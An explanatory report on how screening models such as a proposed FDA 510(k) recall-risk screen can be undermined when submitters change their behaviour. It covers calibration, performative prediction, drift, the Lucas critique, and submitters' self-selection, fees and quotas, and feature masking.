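# When a Screening Model Changes What Is Submitted to It: Biased Projections, Drift and the Limits of Recalibration

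## How a screening model works and how its benefit is projected

A screening model is a statistical model that scores each submission for risk or quality, so that an organisation can accept it, reject it or send it to a person to review. Lenders use such models on loan requests, and employers use them on job applications. A journal could use one on manuscripts, or a regulator on requests to sell a product. Each submission comes from a submitter, the person or firm that gains from a favourable decision.

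An organisation considering a screening model usually uses its own archive to estimate what it would gain. Analysts apply the proposed rule to this historical pool of past submissions and outcomes, then count the mistakes it would have prevented and the working hours it would have saved. The projected gain is the benefit the rule would have had if nobody had behaved differently. But the submitters in the archive never faced the model, and those who do may stay away, apply in greater numbers, change what they report or improve what they offer. A common proposal is to recalibrate the model periodically, adjusting its scores or thresholds to fit newer outcomes, but this may well not be enough.

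### Scores, thresholds and replay

A screening model takes the recorded features of a submission, X, and returns a score f(X) between 0 and 1. The score estimates the probability of an outcome the organisation cares about, such as a loan default or a product recall.

The simplest rule accepts cases that score below a single threshold and rejects those above it. Under this rule, cases are decided automatically even in the middle of the range, where the score carries little information. With two thresholds, the organisation accepts cases below a low threshold ℓ, rejects those above a high threshold h, and sends the rest to a person, which the literature calls deferral. Lowering ℓ or raising h reduces automatic mistakes but gives staff more cases to review.

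Suppose a lender replays such a rule on 1,000 old loans, of which 100 ended in default. The rule would have accepted 400 of them, including 10 defaults, and rejected 100, including 40 defaults. The other 500 would have gone to a loan officer. On paper, the lender halves the number of applications its officers read and avoids 40 of the 100 defaults, but also turns away 60 borrowers who repaid. The projection needs an assumption about the 500 in the middle, because nobody knows what the officers would have decided if they had seen a score. The easiest assumption is that they would have decided as they did the first time.

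The analyst should also replay the rule on cases that were not used to fit the model. A model picks up chance patterns in its fitting data, so it will look better on those data than it is.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual rates. If a model scores 200 submissions at 10% and is well calibrated, about 20 of them will have the outcome. If 40 do, the true risk at that score is twice what the model predicts, even if it ranks the cases well.

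Discrimination is how well the scores rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose two devices that were later recalled scored 0.30 and 0.08, and three that were never recalled scored 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The device at 0.30 outranks all three unrecalled devices, and the device at 0.08 outranks only the one at 0.05. Four of the six possible pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUC is 0.67. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1.

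A model can be well calibrated but rank devices poorly, or the reverse. If one device in ten has a recall, a model that scores every device at 10% is calibrated but useless for telling devices apart, with an AUC of 0.5. Halving all the scores of a good model keeps the devices in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the scores are no longer calibrated. This causes errors in a rule with fixed thresholds. For example, a device that scored 0.30 now scores 0.15 and falls below a rejection threshold of 0.177. Doubling the scores would correct this, but a poor ranking has no fix this simple.

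### The 510(k) pathway

*Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024), for example, proposes a screen for recall risk in medical devices at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Management Science* published the article on 28 August 2026.

Most low-to-moderate-risk devices reach the US market through the 510(k) pathway. In 2022 the FDA cleared over 3,000 submissions this way, compared with fewer than 200 through the three other main routes combined. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate device, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that leave it as safe and effective.

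A predicate can be a device from before 28 May 1976, a device that the FDA has moved down from its high-risk class, or a device that itself came through 510(k). The last option allows long chains in which each device relies on the one before as its predicate, and faults can pass from one device to the next. Anbil, in *The 510(k) Pathway in 2026*, cites a 2023 study of 127 devices with recalls of the most severe class. Of these, 44.1% had been cleared on the basis of a predicate that also had such a recall.

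The FDA uses "recall" to mean a manufacturer's correction or removal of a device that breaks the agency's rules, typically because of a fault or a health hazard. Class 1 recalls involve a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, while Class 3 recalls are unlikely to hurt anyone. Zhalechian and colleagues' model predicts whether a device has at least one recall of any class, so the main results count a Class 3 recall as much as a Class 1 recall. They also tested the classes separately, and the model predicts Class 1 recalls slightly better (AUC 0.78) than Class 3 recalls (0.75).

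### Building the model

The historical pool consists of 31,904 submissions from 2008 to 2020, of which 3,293, or 10.3%, had a recall by the end of 2021. Recalls can come years after clearance, so the newest devices had less time to be recalled. All of the submissions were cleared, because the FDA does not release information on the ones it refuses. Public records do not link devices to their predicates in a structured form, so the researchers wrote a program to extract the predicates from each submission's summary document. They filled gaps by hand and dropped the devices for which they found none, about 3% of the total.

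From this they built 17 predictors, all available on the day of submission. Some cover the device's medical specialty, its product type, its manufacturer's country and whether it sustains life. Others cover how many predicates the manufacturer selected, how old they are and how often they have had recalls. One predictor weights predicate recalls by recency, from full weight for a recall on the submission date to zero for one ten years earlier. Devices that later had a recall had an average of 1.22 Class 2 recalls among their predicates, compared with 0.39 for the other devices.

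The researchers then split the pool at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, with the same share of recalled devices in each part. They tried several kinds of model and chose gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Its AUC was 0.78 in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the model on a held-back part of the training data, and 0.76 on the test set. This means the model ranks a random recalled device above a random unrecalled one about three times in four. Plain logistic regression did as well on the test set.

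Because the data were split at random, the training data include other devices from the same year as a 2012 test device, so the test measures performance on unseen devices from the same years. Zhalechian and colleagues considered splitting by date, which would have come closer to real use, but decided against it because recalls are rare and their frequency fluctuates. That choice is reasonable if the aim is a stable model, but it means that the projection was never tested on devices from later years, let alone on devices from manufacturers who knew about the screen.

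The article gives less evidence on calibration. It has no calibration curve, but its tables allow a rough check. The average score in the test set is 0.10, close to the actual recall rate of 10.3%, and the separate bands below provide further evidence.

### Choosing the thresholds

To set ℓ and h, the researchers minimise a weighted sum of two error rates:

λ · P(score ≤ ℓ, given a recall) + (1 − λ) · P(score ≥ h, given no recall)

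The first term is the share of recalled devices that the rule accepts outright, and the second is the share of unrecalled devices that it rejects. The weight λ represents how much worse it is to accept an unsafe device than to reject a safe one. A rule chosen only to minimize this formula would defer nearly everything, because deferrals don't count as errors. To prevent this, three constraints require the rule to reject at least a set share of recalled devices, accept at least a set share of unrecalled ones, and defer no more than a set share of all submissions.

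In the paper's representative setting, the two minimum shares are 30% and the cap on deferral is 60%. With the resulting thresholds, the model accepts a device if its estimated recall risk is under 6.0% and rejects it if the risk is above 17.7%. An FDA committee examines the rest.

The test set held 9,572 submissions. Working back from the published percentages gives the following counts, which may be off by a few devices.

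| Decision | Score | Submissions | With a recall | No recall recorded | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | below 0.060 | 2,723 | 88 | 2,635 | 3.2% |
| Defer | 0.060 to 0.177 | 5,691 | 575 | 5,116 | 10.1% |
| Reject | above 0.177 | 1,158 | 325 | 833 | 28.1% |
| All | | 9,572 | 988 | 8,584 | 10.3% |

The recall rate rises steeply from band to band, as it should. The middle band also provides evidence of good calibration, since its average score is 0.10 and its actual rate is 10.1%.

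### The headline figures

The rule rejects 12.1% of submissions: 3.4% are devices with a recall and 8.7% are devices without one. It therefore rejects between two and three devices that never had a recall for every recalled device it stops. The authors argue that this does little harm to patients because a near-identical product, the predicate or something like it, usually remains on sale. They leave the cost to manufacturers out of the analysis. They also compare the 12.1% with the roughly 5% of submissions that the FDA already refuses, but all the devices in the pool had got past the FDA, so most of the new rejections would be in addition to the existing ones.

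The workload falls by 40.5%, which is the share of submissions that no longer go to a committee (28.4% accepted plus 12.1% rejected). This measure weights every file equally and omits the brief human check that the authors want for automatic decisions. If the clear-cut files were already quicker to review, the saving in hours would be smaller.

The published improvement in the recall rate is 32.9%, because the rule stops 325 of 988 recalled devices. This lowers the recall rate from 10.3% to 6.9% only if the rejected devices stay in the denominator. Among the 8,414 devices that would still reach the market, 663 would have a recall, or 7.9%, which is an improvement of about 24%. The published measure can improve through rejection alone. Rejecting 12.1% of submissions at random would improve it by about 12% without making the average device on the market any safer.

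There is also a slip in the article's wording that can mislead a reader about the error rates. The text has 8.9% of *accepted* devices going on to a recall and 9.7% of *rejected* devices having none. Read that way, the figures contradict the rest of the results:

- Rejected devices are 12.1% of the pool, and 9.7% of that is 1.2% of the pool. The authors themselves put false rejections at 8.7%. Unrecalled devices are 89.7% of the pool, and 9.7% of *that* is 8.7%.
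- Accepted devices are 28.4% of the pool, and 8.9% of that would be 2.5%. But the rule accepts 30.7% of unrecalled devices, which is already 27.5% of the pool and leaves only about 0.9% for recalled ones. Recalled devices are 10.3% of the pool, and 8.9% of that is 0.9%.

The 8.9% figure is the share of recalled devices that the rule accepts, and 9.7% is the share of unrecalled devices that it rejects. The appendix's labels for these numbers, "Accept Unsafe" and "Reject Safe", are consistent with this reading. Only 3.2% of accepted devices are later recalled, which is much better than the text suggests, but 72% of rejected devices have no recall on record, which is much worse.

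The last step is to estimate the money saved. For the 325 recalled devices that the rule would have stopped, the researchers counted about 47.1 million recalled units in FDA data. They priced these at the average amount that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, allows for products in the same specialty, which gave a total of $5.5 to $5.6 billion for the test set. Scaled to about 3,000 submissions a year, this is $1.7 billion annually, or about 1.1% of US spending on devices. The researchers call this a rough estimate. It leaves out injuries and lawsuits, which would raise it. But it also treats every recalled unit as a cost avoided, although patients would have used other devices instead, some of which are also recalled.

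### What the projection holds fixed

Zhalechian and colleagues assume that the committee takes the same action on every deferred device as it took historically. Since the pool contains only cleared devices, every deferred device counts as cleared, including the 575 that were later recalled. They point out that a single threshold at 0.177 would therefore produce the same safety result. The low threshold only saves work, and the whole 32.9% comes from rejecting the 1,158 devices with the highest scores.

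They describe the assumption as conservative, which is true of the committees, since reviewers with a risk score and fewer files to review might well catch some of the 575. But it is not conservative about manufacturers, because the replay assumes that the same firms would submit the same devices with the same predicates.

The study's tables show how much a projection can change even when submitters' behavior does not. The chosen thresholds stopped 41.3% of recalled devices in the training data but 32.9% in the test data, so a fifth of the apparent gain was lost on new devices from the same pool. With deferral capped at 80%, the rule was supposed to reject at least 30% of recalled devices. It rejected 30.1% in training and 19.9% in the test.

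The result also depends on the choice of settings. A deferral cap of 40% raises the improvement to 58.6% but rejects 31.7% of all submissions. With no deferral, the improvement is 90.5% and the rejection rate is 71.6%, but no regulator could run such a screen. The analysis has also changed over time. Harvard Kennedy School, where one author works, publicised an earlier version with a 38.9% improvement and savings of $2.4 to $2.7 billion a year.

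All of this remains a projection, and the FDA does not appear to have adopted this screen or a similar one. In May 2026 it announced an upgraded AI assistant for its staff and a merged data platform, but these are general tools, not a rule for clearing devices by recall risk.

In their closing discussion, Zhalechian and colleagues warn that fully disclosing the model could lead applicants to game it by masking the factors that raise their risk of rejection. They suggest publishing the main risk factors but keeping the thresholds and the finer details of the model secret. They also propose that an oversight committee audit recent decisions and adjust the thresholds, and they call for randomised experiments to validate the policy.

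They also caution that their projected reductions depend on the mix of submissions in the historical pool. The policy could change that mix, for example by deterring some higher-risk devices or attracting more low-risk ones, and so "introduce endogeneity and bias the projected gains". Endogeneity here means that the submissions depend on the rule being evaluated. They think periodic recalibration may help the algorithm adapt to new patterns and reduce the drift that manufacturers' behaviour causes, "but it may not fully eliminate such effects".

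## What endogeneity and drift mean here

Endogeneity and drift each have several meanings in statistics, and mixing them up leads to practical mistakes. For example, a team might check its data for drift after launch, find none, and conclude that its projection was sound, even though submitters had changed their behaviour before the model scored any files.

### The population a model produces

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the notation that most of this literature now uses. In this notation, θ is a deployed model and D(θ) is the population of submissions and outcomes that results from using it. The function D, which gives a population for every possible model, is called the distribution map. For a screen, θ has to include the thresholds as well as the scores, because submitters care about decisions. If the FDA moved its rejection threshold from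 17.7% to 15%, θ would change, and the population could change too, even though every score stayed the same.

Now write D0 for the historical pool. Analysts calculate the projected gain on D0, but the organisation will get the gain on D(θ):

actual gain = gain(θ, D0) + [gain(θ, D(θ)) − gain(θ, D0)]

The first term is the projection, and the bracketed part is the error that endogeneity causes. In a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) similarly split a model's loss into the loss under current conditions and the change that comes from deploying the model.

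Endogeneity here means that D(θ) differs from D0 *because of* θ. Perdomo and colleagues treat D(θ) as the result of an intervention. It is the population that would exist if somebody set the model to θ and changed nothing else. A difference between this year's submissions and those of 2015 therefore shows endogeneity only if it would not have arisen without the screen.

In its basic form, the map depends only on the current model, so the same model produces the same population whenever it is used. Manufacturers need time to learn about a rule, and longer to redesign a product, so D(θ) is best understood as the population after they have adjusted.

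### Four ways the population can change

A screen can change who submits (a participation response). It can change what submitters report about a device of a given risk, which is masking if they do it to get a better score. It can also change the true risk, usually because the submitter improves the device, but sometimes because the decision itself affects the risk. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Lastly, the screen can change which outcomes are recorded. A rejected device never goes on sale, so it is never recalled, and the file contains outcomes only for accepted devices (selective labels).

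If r is a submission's true risk, x its reported features and y its outcome, the data on file depend on four factors:

p(r) · p(x | r) · p(y | r) · p(recorded | x)

The rule can change all of them except p(y | r), which is fixed because r is defined as the probability of the outcome. Participation and improvement both change p(r), so they can be hard to tell apart.

Suppose 900 devices look safe and each have a 5% chance of a recall, while 100 look risky and each have a 50% chance. The screen rejects every device that looks risky. The table shows the average results if the makers of 50 risky devices respond in different ways. The "true" rate is the recall rate that would result if all the submitted devices went on sale.

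| Response | Submissions | True recall rate | Accepted | Recall rate on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 1,000 | 9.5% | 900 | 5.0% |
| Makers withhold 50 risky devices | 950 | 7.4% | 900 | 5.0% |
| Makers disguise 50 risky devices as safe | 1,000 | 9.5% | 950 | 7.4% |
| Makers redesign 50 risky devices to be safe | 1,000 | 7.3% | 950 | 5.0% |

Even when nobody responds, the recall rate on file is 5.0%, while the true rate is 9.5%. The 510(k) screen would create a smaller gap, with 7.9% on file against 10.3% for all the test devices. Withholding and redesign produce almost the same true rate and exactly the same rate on file, even though withholding removes 50 products and redesign gives patients 50 better ones.

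Zhalechian and colleagues think their screen could lead to improvement, because they expect some openness about the criteria to push manufacturers towards safer designs.

### Three neighbouring ideas

In a regression textbook, endogeneity means that an explanatory variable is correlated with the error term, often because the analyst has left something out. This probably happens in the 510(k) data, where US firms made 81% of the devices with a recall but only 70% of the others. Zhalechian and colleagues suspect that this is partly because US firms face more frequent inspections and a different liability regime, which bring more faults to light. If so, the coefficient on "US" is a biased measure of how well US firms build devices. That bias exists whether or not anyone uses a screen, and it doesn't harm forecasts of which devices will have recalls. Conversely, an analyst could estimate every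 causal effect in the archive perfectly and still misjudge D(θ).

D0 also has an ordinary sample selection problem, because it lacks the submissions that the FDA refused. The agency could fix this by releasing them. But no archive can correct for the difference between D0 and D(θ), because nobody who made the archived submissions was responding to θ.

Goodhart's law is closer to the subject. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Its example is a family that buys books after learning that a model of student success counts the books in a household. In the table above, only the disguised devices fit this description. When makers withhold risky devices or really improve them, the features predict recalls as well as before, but the projection is still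 wrong. The paper also points out that a population can change without any manipulation. If a navigation app sends enough drivers down the fastest road, that road stops being the fastest.

### Lucas's argument

Economists met this problem long before machine learning. The best-known statement is from 1976, when Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the use of large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. In simplified form, those models looked like this:

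next state = F(current state, policy, b, random shocks)

Here b is a set of numbers that describe behaviour, such as how much of an extra dollar households spend. Economists estimated b from past data, put in a different policy and calculated the result. This works only if b stays the same under the new policy, and Lucas argued that it would not:

1. The relations in the model summarise the decisions of households and firms.
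2. People make the decisions that are best for them given what they expect, including what they expect from policy.
3. A new policy rule changes what people expect.
4. Therefore a new rule changes b, and a simulation that keeps the old b is invalid, however well the model has forecast in the past.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier researchers estimated its effect by assuming that firms would regard any change in the credit as permanent. But governments use such credits to fight recessions, so firms expect them to end and hurry to buy while the discount lasts. Lucas calculated that if the credit is typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on would raise the stock of equipment that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. In an extreme case the ratio was about 7.

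Lucas also discussed an early practice similar to recalibration. When a forecasting equation's recent predictions were too high, economists lowered its intercept by the average error. Lucas agreed that this improved short-term forecasts and thought it would be foolish not to do it. But he argued that forecasting well in the short term is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a different policy.

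The first premise holds for only some features of a device screen. A manufacturer decides which predicates to declare, but it cannot decide whether a ventilator sustains life. The second is plausible, since firms choose predicates in order to get clearance, and a score that penalises predicates with recalls changes which choice is best. The third depends on what manufacturers know. Lucas accepted that if a government changes policy without announcing a pattern, people learn of it only gradually and respond in unsystematic, unpredictable ways. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them into their confidence. Keeping the 510(k) thresholds secret, as proposed, may reduce masking, but by Lucas's argument it would also make the remaining response harder to forecast.

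The main objection to Lucas is empirical. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited the 1976 paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique. Many estimated relations seemed to survive policy changes.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, showed how this could happen even if Lucas's theory is right. He simulated an economy in which people anticipate policy and the central bank changes its rule about as much as the US Federal Reserve had. He then fitted the simulated data with a simple model that ignored expectations. Its parameters stayed largely stable because the policy changes were modest and the link from policy to behaviour was weak.

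However, the tests behind such findings may be flawed. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, point out that the usual tests assume random errors of the same size before and after a policy change. The shift in US monetary policy around 1980 also changed the size of the errors, which made the tests likely to miss real changes in the parameters. After correcting for this, they found instability in both simulated and actual US data.

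Economists still treat the critique as a serious but manageable limitation. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that the public may take a long time to notice a small change in policy. *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) shows that, in a broad family of models, the measured effects of past policy surprises and announcements are enough to work out what a different rule would do. The 510(k) archive has no comparable measurements, because the FDA never used a recall score on any of those devices.

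Lucas therefore gives good reason to expect a response, but the size of that response has to be measured. Rudebusch's two reasons for reassurance are weaker in the 510(k) case. The rule change would be large, since the screen would reject 12.1% of devices that the FDA had cleared, and the link to firms' behaviour is direct, since clearance determines whether a firm can sell its product.

### Kinds of drift

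Drift is any change over time in the submissions, the outcomes or the relation between them, whatever its cause. There are three standard kinds.

In covariate shift, the distribution of features, p(x), changes while the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. This would happen if manufacturers submitted more imaging software and fewer hip implants, but each type of device was as risky as before.

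The base rate can also change. Suppose stricter inspections double the odds of a recall for every device. A device that scored 10% now has a risk of about 18%. Here p(y | x) changes too, but uniformly, so the ranking of devices stays the same.

Finally, the relation between features and outcomes can change unevenly, so that a feature that used to indicate danger no longer does, or one that didn't now does. This is often called concept shift. Masking typically causes it, because the devices that look safe become a mixture of safe devices and disguised ones.

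The vocabulary for causes is less settled. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call a shift endogenous if deploying the model causes it, and exogenous if the cause is external, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. But *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "endogenous drift" for any change in how one variable in the system affects another. If a new sterilisation method made a plastic safer, the change would be exogenous in the first sense but endogenous in the second. This report uses endogeneity in the first sense.

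Drift can occur without endogeneity. The share of 510(k) devices with a recall fluctuated during the study period, although there was no screen for anyone to respond to. Lucas also noted that some of the drift in economic models comes from new technology rather than from people adapting to policy.

Endogeneity can also occur without later drift. If the makers of the 50 disguised devices in the table hear about the screen before it starts and adjust at once, the recall rate among accepted devices is 7.4% in the first year, not the 5.0% that the analysts projected, and it stays at 7.4% in later years. A monitor that compares each year with the last will detect no change, but one that compares the new data with the historical pool would detect the jump, provided that enough recalls have had time to happen. A one-off deployment, such as a single round of grants with published criteria, has no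 later data to drift, but the projection can be just as wrong.

Updating the model can turn endogeneity into continuing drift. If the organisation replaces θ₁ with θ₂, the population moves from D(θ₁) to D(θ₂). *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that each update is likely to cause further changes that need another response.

In practice both sources of change operate together. Write Dₜ(θ) for the population in year t with the screen and Dₜ(none) for the population in the same year without it. Any rate calculated on these populations then splits into two parts:

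Dₜ(θ) − D0 = [Dₜ(θ) − Dₜ(none)] + [Dₜ(none) − D0]

The first bracket is endogeneity and the second is drift from other causes. The two are hard to measure separately because nobody observes Dₜ(none) once every submission goes through the screen.

### Hard cases

If a manufacturer resubmits a device unchanged after the screen rejects it, that is a participation response, even though no new firm has entered. If the makers of all 100 risky devices in the example resubmit once, there are 1,100 submissions, and the average risk per submission rises from 9.5% to 13.2%. The average risk per device stays the same. Some firms presumably also resubmit after an ordinary FDA refusal, so only the additional resubmissions count as endogenous. Resubmission also shows a limit of the memoryless map, since this year's submissions now depend on last year's rejections.

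A firm that changes its declared predicate is harder to classify. Applicants must name at least one predicate but do not have to list every device that would qualify. If a firm drops a predicate with a recent recall and names a cleaner one for the same device, the change is masking, because the firm's score falls but its true risk does not. If the firm instead designs the device around a safer predicate from the start, the change is improvement, even though the form may look identical. A firm may also change predicates for reasons unrelated to the screen. In 2023 the FDA published draft guidance that advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls. A firm that switches because of the guidance would have done so without the screen, so its choice is part of the drift from other causes.

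When a firm redesigns a device to make it safer, the device's true risk changes, but its score under the 510(k) model might not, because none of the model's predictors measures engineering. If the firm replaces a faulty battery and keeps the same predicates, the score stays the same and is now too high. The screen itself gives the firm little reason to make such a repair, unless the device goes to a committee that can take the new battery into account. A redesign is endogenous only if the firm did it because of the screen, rather than, for example, because a competitor had just had a recall.

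The last case is a new technology that arrives in the same year as the model. If it would have arrived anyway, the change is drift without endogeneity, but a simple comparison of the years before and after launch would attribute it to the screen. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, offer a model for such mixtures:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) · D(θ) + αₜ · Pₜ

Pₜ is a population that changes for outside reasons, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is its weight. In the formula, the deployed model has no effect on Pₜ, but this may be false for medical devices. The 510(k) model tends to give higher risk scores to devices with recent predicates, and devices that use a new technology often have no older predicates to cite. The screen could therefore deter firms from submitting some of these devices. The arrival of the technology would still be exogenous, but the number of firms that submit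 devices using it would depend partly on θ.

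## How submitters respond to being screened

Models of participation, masking and improvement all start from the same comparison: submitters act when the expected gain is larger than the cost.

### Deciding whether to submit

A screen can change who applies even if nobody alters an application. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models a firm that screens job candidates with a classifier, which passes or fails each one. Candidates who pass take an accurate test, such as a trial period, and the firm hires those who turn out to be qualified. Being hired is worth 1 to a candidate, and taking the test costs the candidate c, which is between 0 and 1.

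Candidates don't know whether they will pass the screen or whether they are qualified. For each group of candidates, such as an occupation, the firm publishes the classifier's precision, which is the share of those passing the screen who are qualified. The expected gain from applying is then

P(pass) · (precision − c)

because a candidate who fails the screen pays nothing and gains nothing. Only the bracket can be negative, so candidates apply if precision is at least c. The chance of passing doesn't affect the decision, as long as it isn't zero.

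A stricter screen can therefore attract more applicants than a lenient one. Suppose c is 0.7 and a group has 100 candidates, of whom 30 are qualified. A lenient screen would pass 40 of them, including 26 who are qualified. Its precision is 0.65, which is below c, so nobody applies. A stricter screen would pass 25, including 20 who are qualified. Its precision is 0.8, which is above c, so all 100 apply, because those who pass can expect the trial to be worth their time.

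The firm therefore has a lot of control over its applicant pool. If the share of qualified candidates is below c in every group, and the classifier can treat groups differently, the classifier with the highest accuracy among applicants leads only the group it can classify best to apply. Horowitz and colleagues show that a fairness constraint limits this control. If the classifier has to pass the same share of every group, groups apply in order of how many qualified members they have, and the firm can only choose the cutoff in that order.

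They tested the model on two public datasets, one from a census with four racial groups and the other from a bank with ten occupational groups. The data were real, but the researchers simulated the decisions to apply. They compared ordinary training with two alternatives. The first adjusted only the ordinary model's threshold to account for the candidates' response, and the second trained the whole model to account for it. The table shows accuracy among those who applied, with the average number of groups applying in brackets.

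| Data and cost of the test | Ordinary training | Threshold adjusted | Whole model trained for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, c = 0.7 | 85.2% (3.0 of 4) | 87.4% (2.1) | 91.1% (1.1) |
| Census, c = 0.8 | 87.8%* (0.1 of 4) | 90.1% (1.2) | 90.5% (1.0) |
| Bank, c = 0.7 | 80.9%* (5.4 of 10) | 90.0% (1.5) | 90.1% (1.8) |
| Bank, c = 0.8 | nobody applied | 86.4% (2.4) | 88.7% (1.1) |

*Nobody applied in some of the ten runs.

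Only 24% of the people in the census data and 16% of those in the bank data counted as qualified, so an expensive test was worth taking only if the screen was precise. With ordinary training and a test cost of 0.8, almost nobody applied. Classifiers trained to account for how candidates would respond were more accurate, but partly because they discouraged hard-to-classify groups from applying. Many qualified candidates also stayed away, which an organisation would miss if it checked accuracy only among its applicants.

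The simulation also makes the response unusually easy to predict, because everyone in a group makes the same decision and nobody knows anything about their own ability beyond the published figure. Real submitters often know more, and their decisions will be less uniform.

### Manufacturers and authors pay up front

A medical device manufacturer pays to prepare a 510(k) submission whether or not the device is cleared. If clearance is worth V and the submission costs C, the firm submits when its chance of clearance is above C/V.

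The FDA now refuses about 5% of submissions, and the proposed screen would reject 12.1% of the rest. A manufacturer that didn't know its device's score would see its chance of clearance fall from about 95% to about 84%. Few firms would decide not to submit because of that, unless submitting cost nearly as much as clearance was worth. But a manufacturer that knew its device scored above the rejection threshold would have almost no chance of clearance, and would save money by not submitting. How much the screen changes who submits therefore depends on how well firms can estimate their own scores. Devices with low scores would get a quick decision, whereas the FDA now aims to decide within 90 days, so submitting a low-risk device would become more attractive.

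*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) studies a similar decision for authors. Submitting to an elite journal has a cost c, which includes the delay if the journal rejects the paper, and publication there has a value v. Authors know roughly how good their papers are, and submit when their chance of acceptance is above c/v. If v is five times c, every author with a chance above 20% submits. If v then doubles, the cut-off falls to 10%.

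In this model of peer review, less accurate review attracts more submissions because weak papers have a better chance of getting in, but in the hiring model, a very inaccurate screen discourages candidates from applying. The models differ because a weak candidate who passes the firm's screen still has to take and pay for an accurate test, while a weak paper that gets past the reviewers is published. Device makers are more like researchers submitting papers, since a risky device that gets past the screen goes on sale, and a recall may come years later or never. The 510(k) model ranks a recalled device above an unrecalled one only about three times in four, so the makers of some risky devices would have good reason to submit them.

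Bergstrom and Gross also describe a feedback loop in which more submissions overload the good reviewers, review becomes less accurate, and still more authors decide that a weak paper is worth a try. They think it unlikely that this would continue until every author submitted everything. A heavier workload wouldn't make a statistical model less accurate, but the 510(k) proposal would still send about 59% of files to committees, where the same loop could start if submissions rose.

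### Fees and quotas

Submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, mostly because of manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to reject without review. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) lists the limits that followed at other venues. The preprint repository arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month since 1 October 2026, after its monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years to 40,363. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* set an annual quota in July, after its submissions tripled in a year. *California Management Review* introduced a fee in September because its existing caps had not been enough.

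Cheaper writing caused the rise in submissions, so in the terms used above it is drift from an outside cause. The limits are rules, and they change the pool even though they don't look at the papers. Under a quota, authors have to choose which of their own papers to send. Lawford derives how much this helps if the values of an author's papers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An author with M papers who may submit K of them submits papers with an average value of

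1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1))

If an author has ten papers and a quota of two, the submitted papers average 0.86, compared with 0.5 if the author sent all ten. With twenty papers and the same quota, the average rises to 0.93. The formula assumes that authors can rank their own work, and there is some evidence that they can. At one machine learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

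A fee lets a strong author submit more papers than a quota would, because anyone can submit an extra paper that is worth the fee. But authors differ in how sensitive they are to the fee. In a simple case where each author has ten papers and the quota is two, Lawford finds that the quota produces the better pool once the standard deviation of this sensitivity exceeds about 15% of its mean. If authors have many more papers to choose from, a fee high enough to limit submissions can exclude the more sensitive authors completely.

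Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, points out that a fee selects the authors who most value the attempt, and their papers aren't necessarily the best. Of the 500 economics journals Fourie checked, 113 charged a fee, including 68% of the top fifty and 2% of the bottom fifty. The median fee was $143. Authors deterred by one journal's fee usually submit to another, so a journal can improve its own pool without reducing the total amount of reviewing. A device manufacturer has fewer alternatives, because the other routes to the US market are small.

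These results about fees and quotas come from models, and submitters may respond less than the models predict. Lawford cites a survey of authors at a computer science conference, whose median estimate of their chance of acceptance was 70% when the actual rate was about 25%. People that optimistic will keep submitting after a screen has become much stricter.

### Changing the features

The standard model of masking comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*. The organisation announces its rule first. Each submitter then compares the true features, x, with other features it could report, x′, and chooses the x′ that maximises

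V · accepted(x′) − cost(x, x′)

Here V is the value of a favourable decision, and accepted(x′) is 1 if the rule accepts those features and 0 if it doesn't. A submitter whose true features already pass has no reason to change them. One whose true features would fail changes them if it can get accepted at a cost below V. If each point of the score costs k to change, every failing submitter within V/k points of the threshold moves across it. They stop there because a better score brings no further gain, so scores can cluster just past the threshold.

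Suppose a screen rejects devices scoring above 18%, and would reject 100 devices with scores spread evenly from 18% to 38%. Suppose also that the scores are accurate, so about 28 of these devices would have a recall. Clearance is worth $200,000 to each maker, and lowering the score costs $50,000 per percentage point, so each maker can afford to lower its score by up to 4 points. The 20 devices between 18% and 22% move to just below the threshold, and the other 80 stay where they are.

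The 20 disguised devices have an average true risk of 20%, so about four of them will be recalled. The screen rejects a fifth fewer devices but prevents only a seventh fewer recalls, because the devices nearest the threshold are the least risky of those it rejects. Their makers spend about $2 million in total without making any device safer. If clearance were worth more than $1 million to each maker, they would disguise all 100 devices and the screen would stop none of them.

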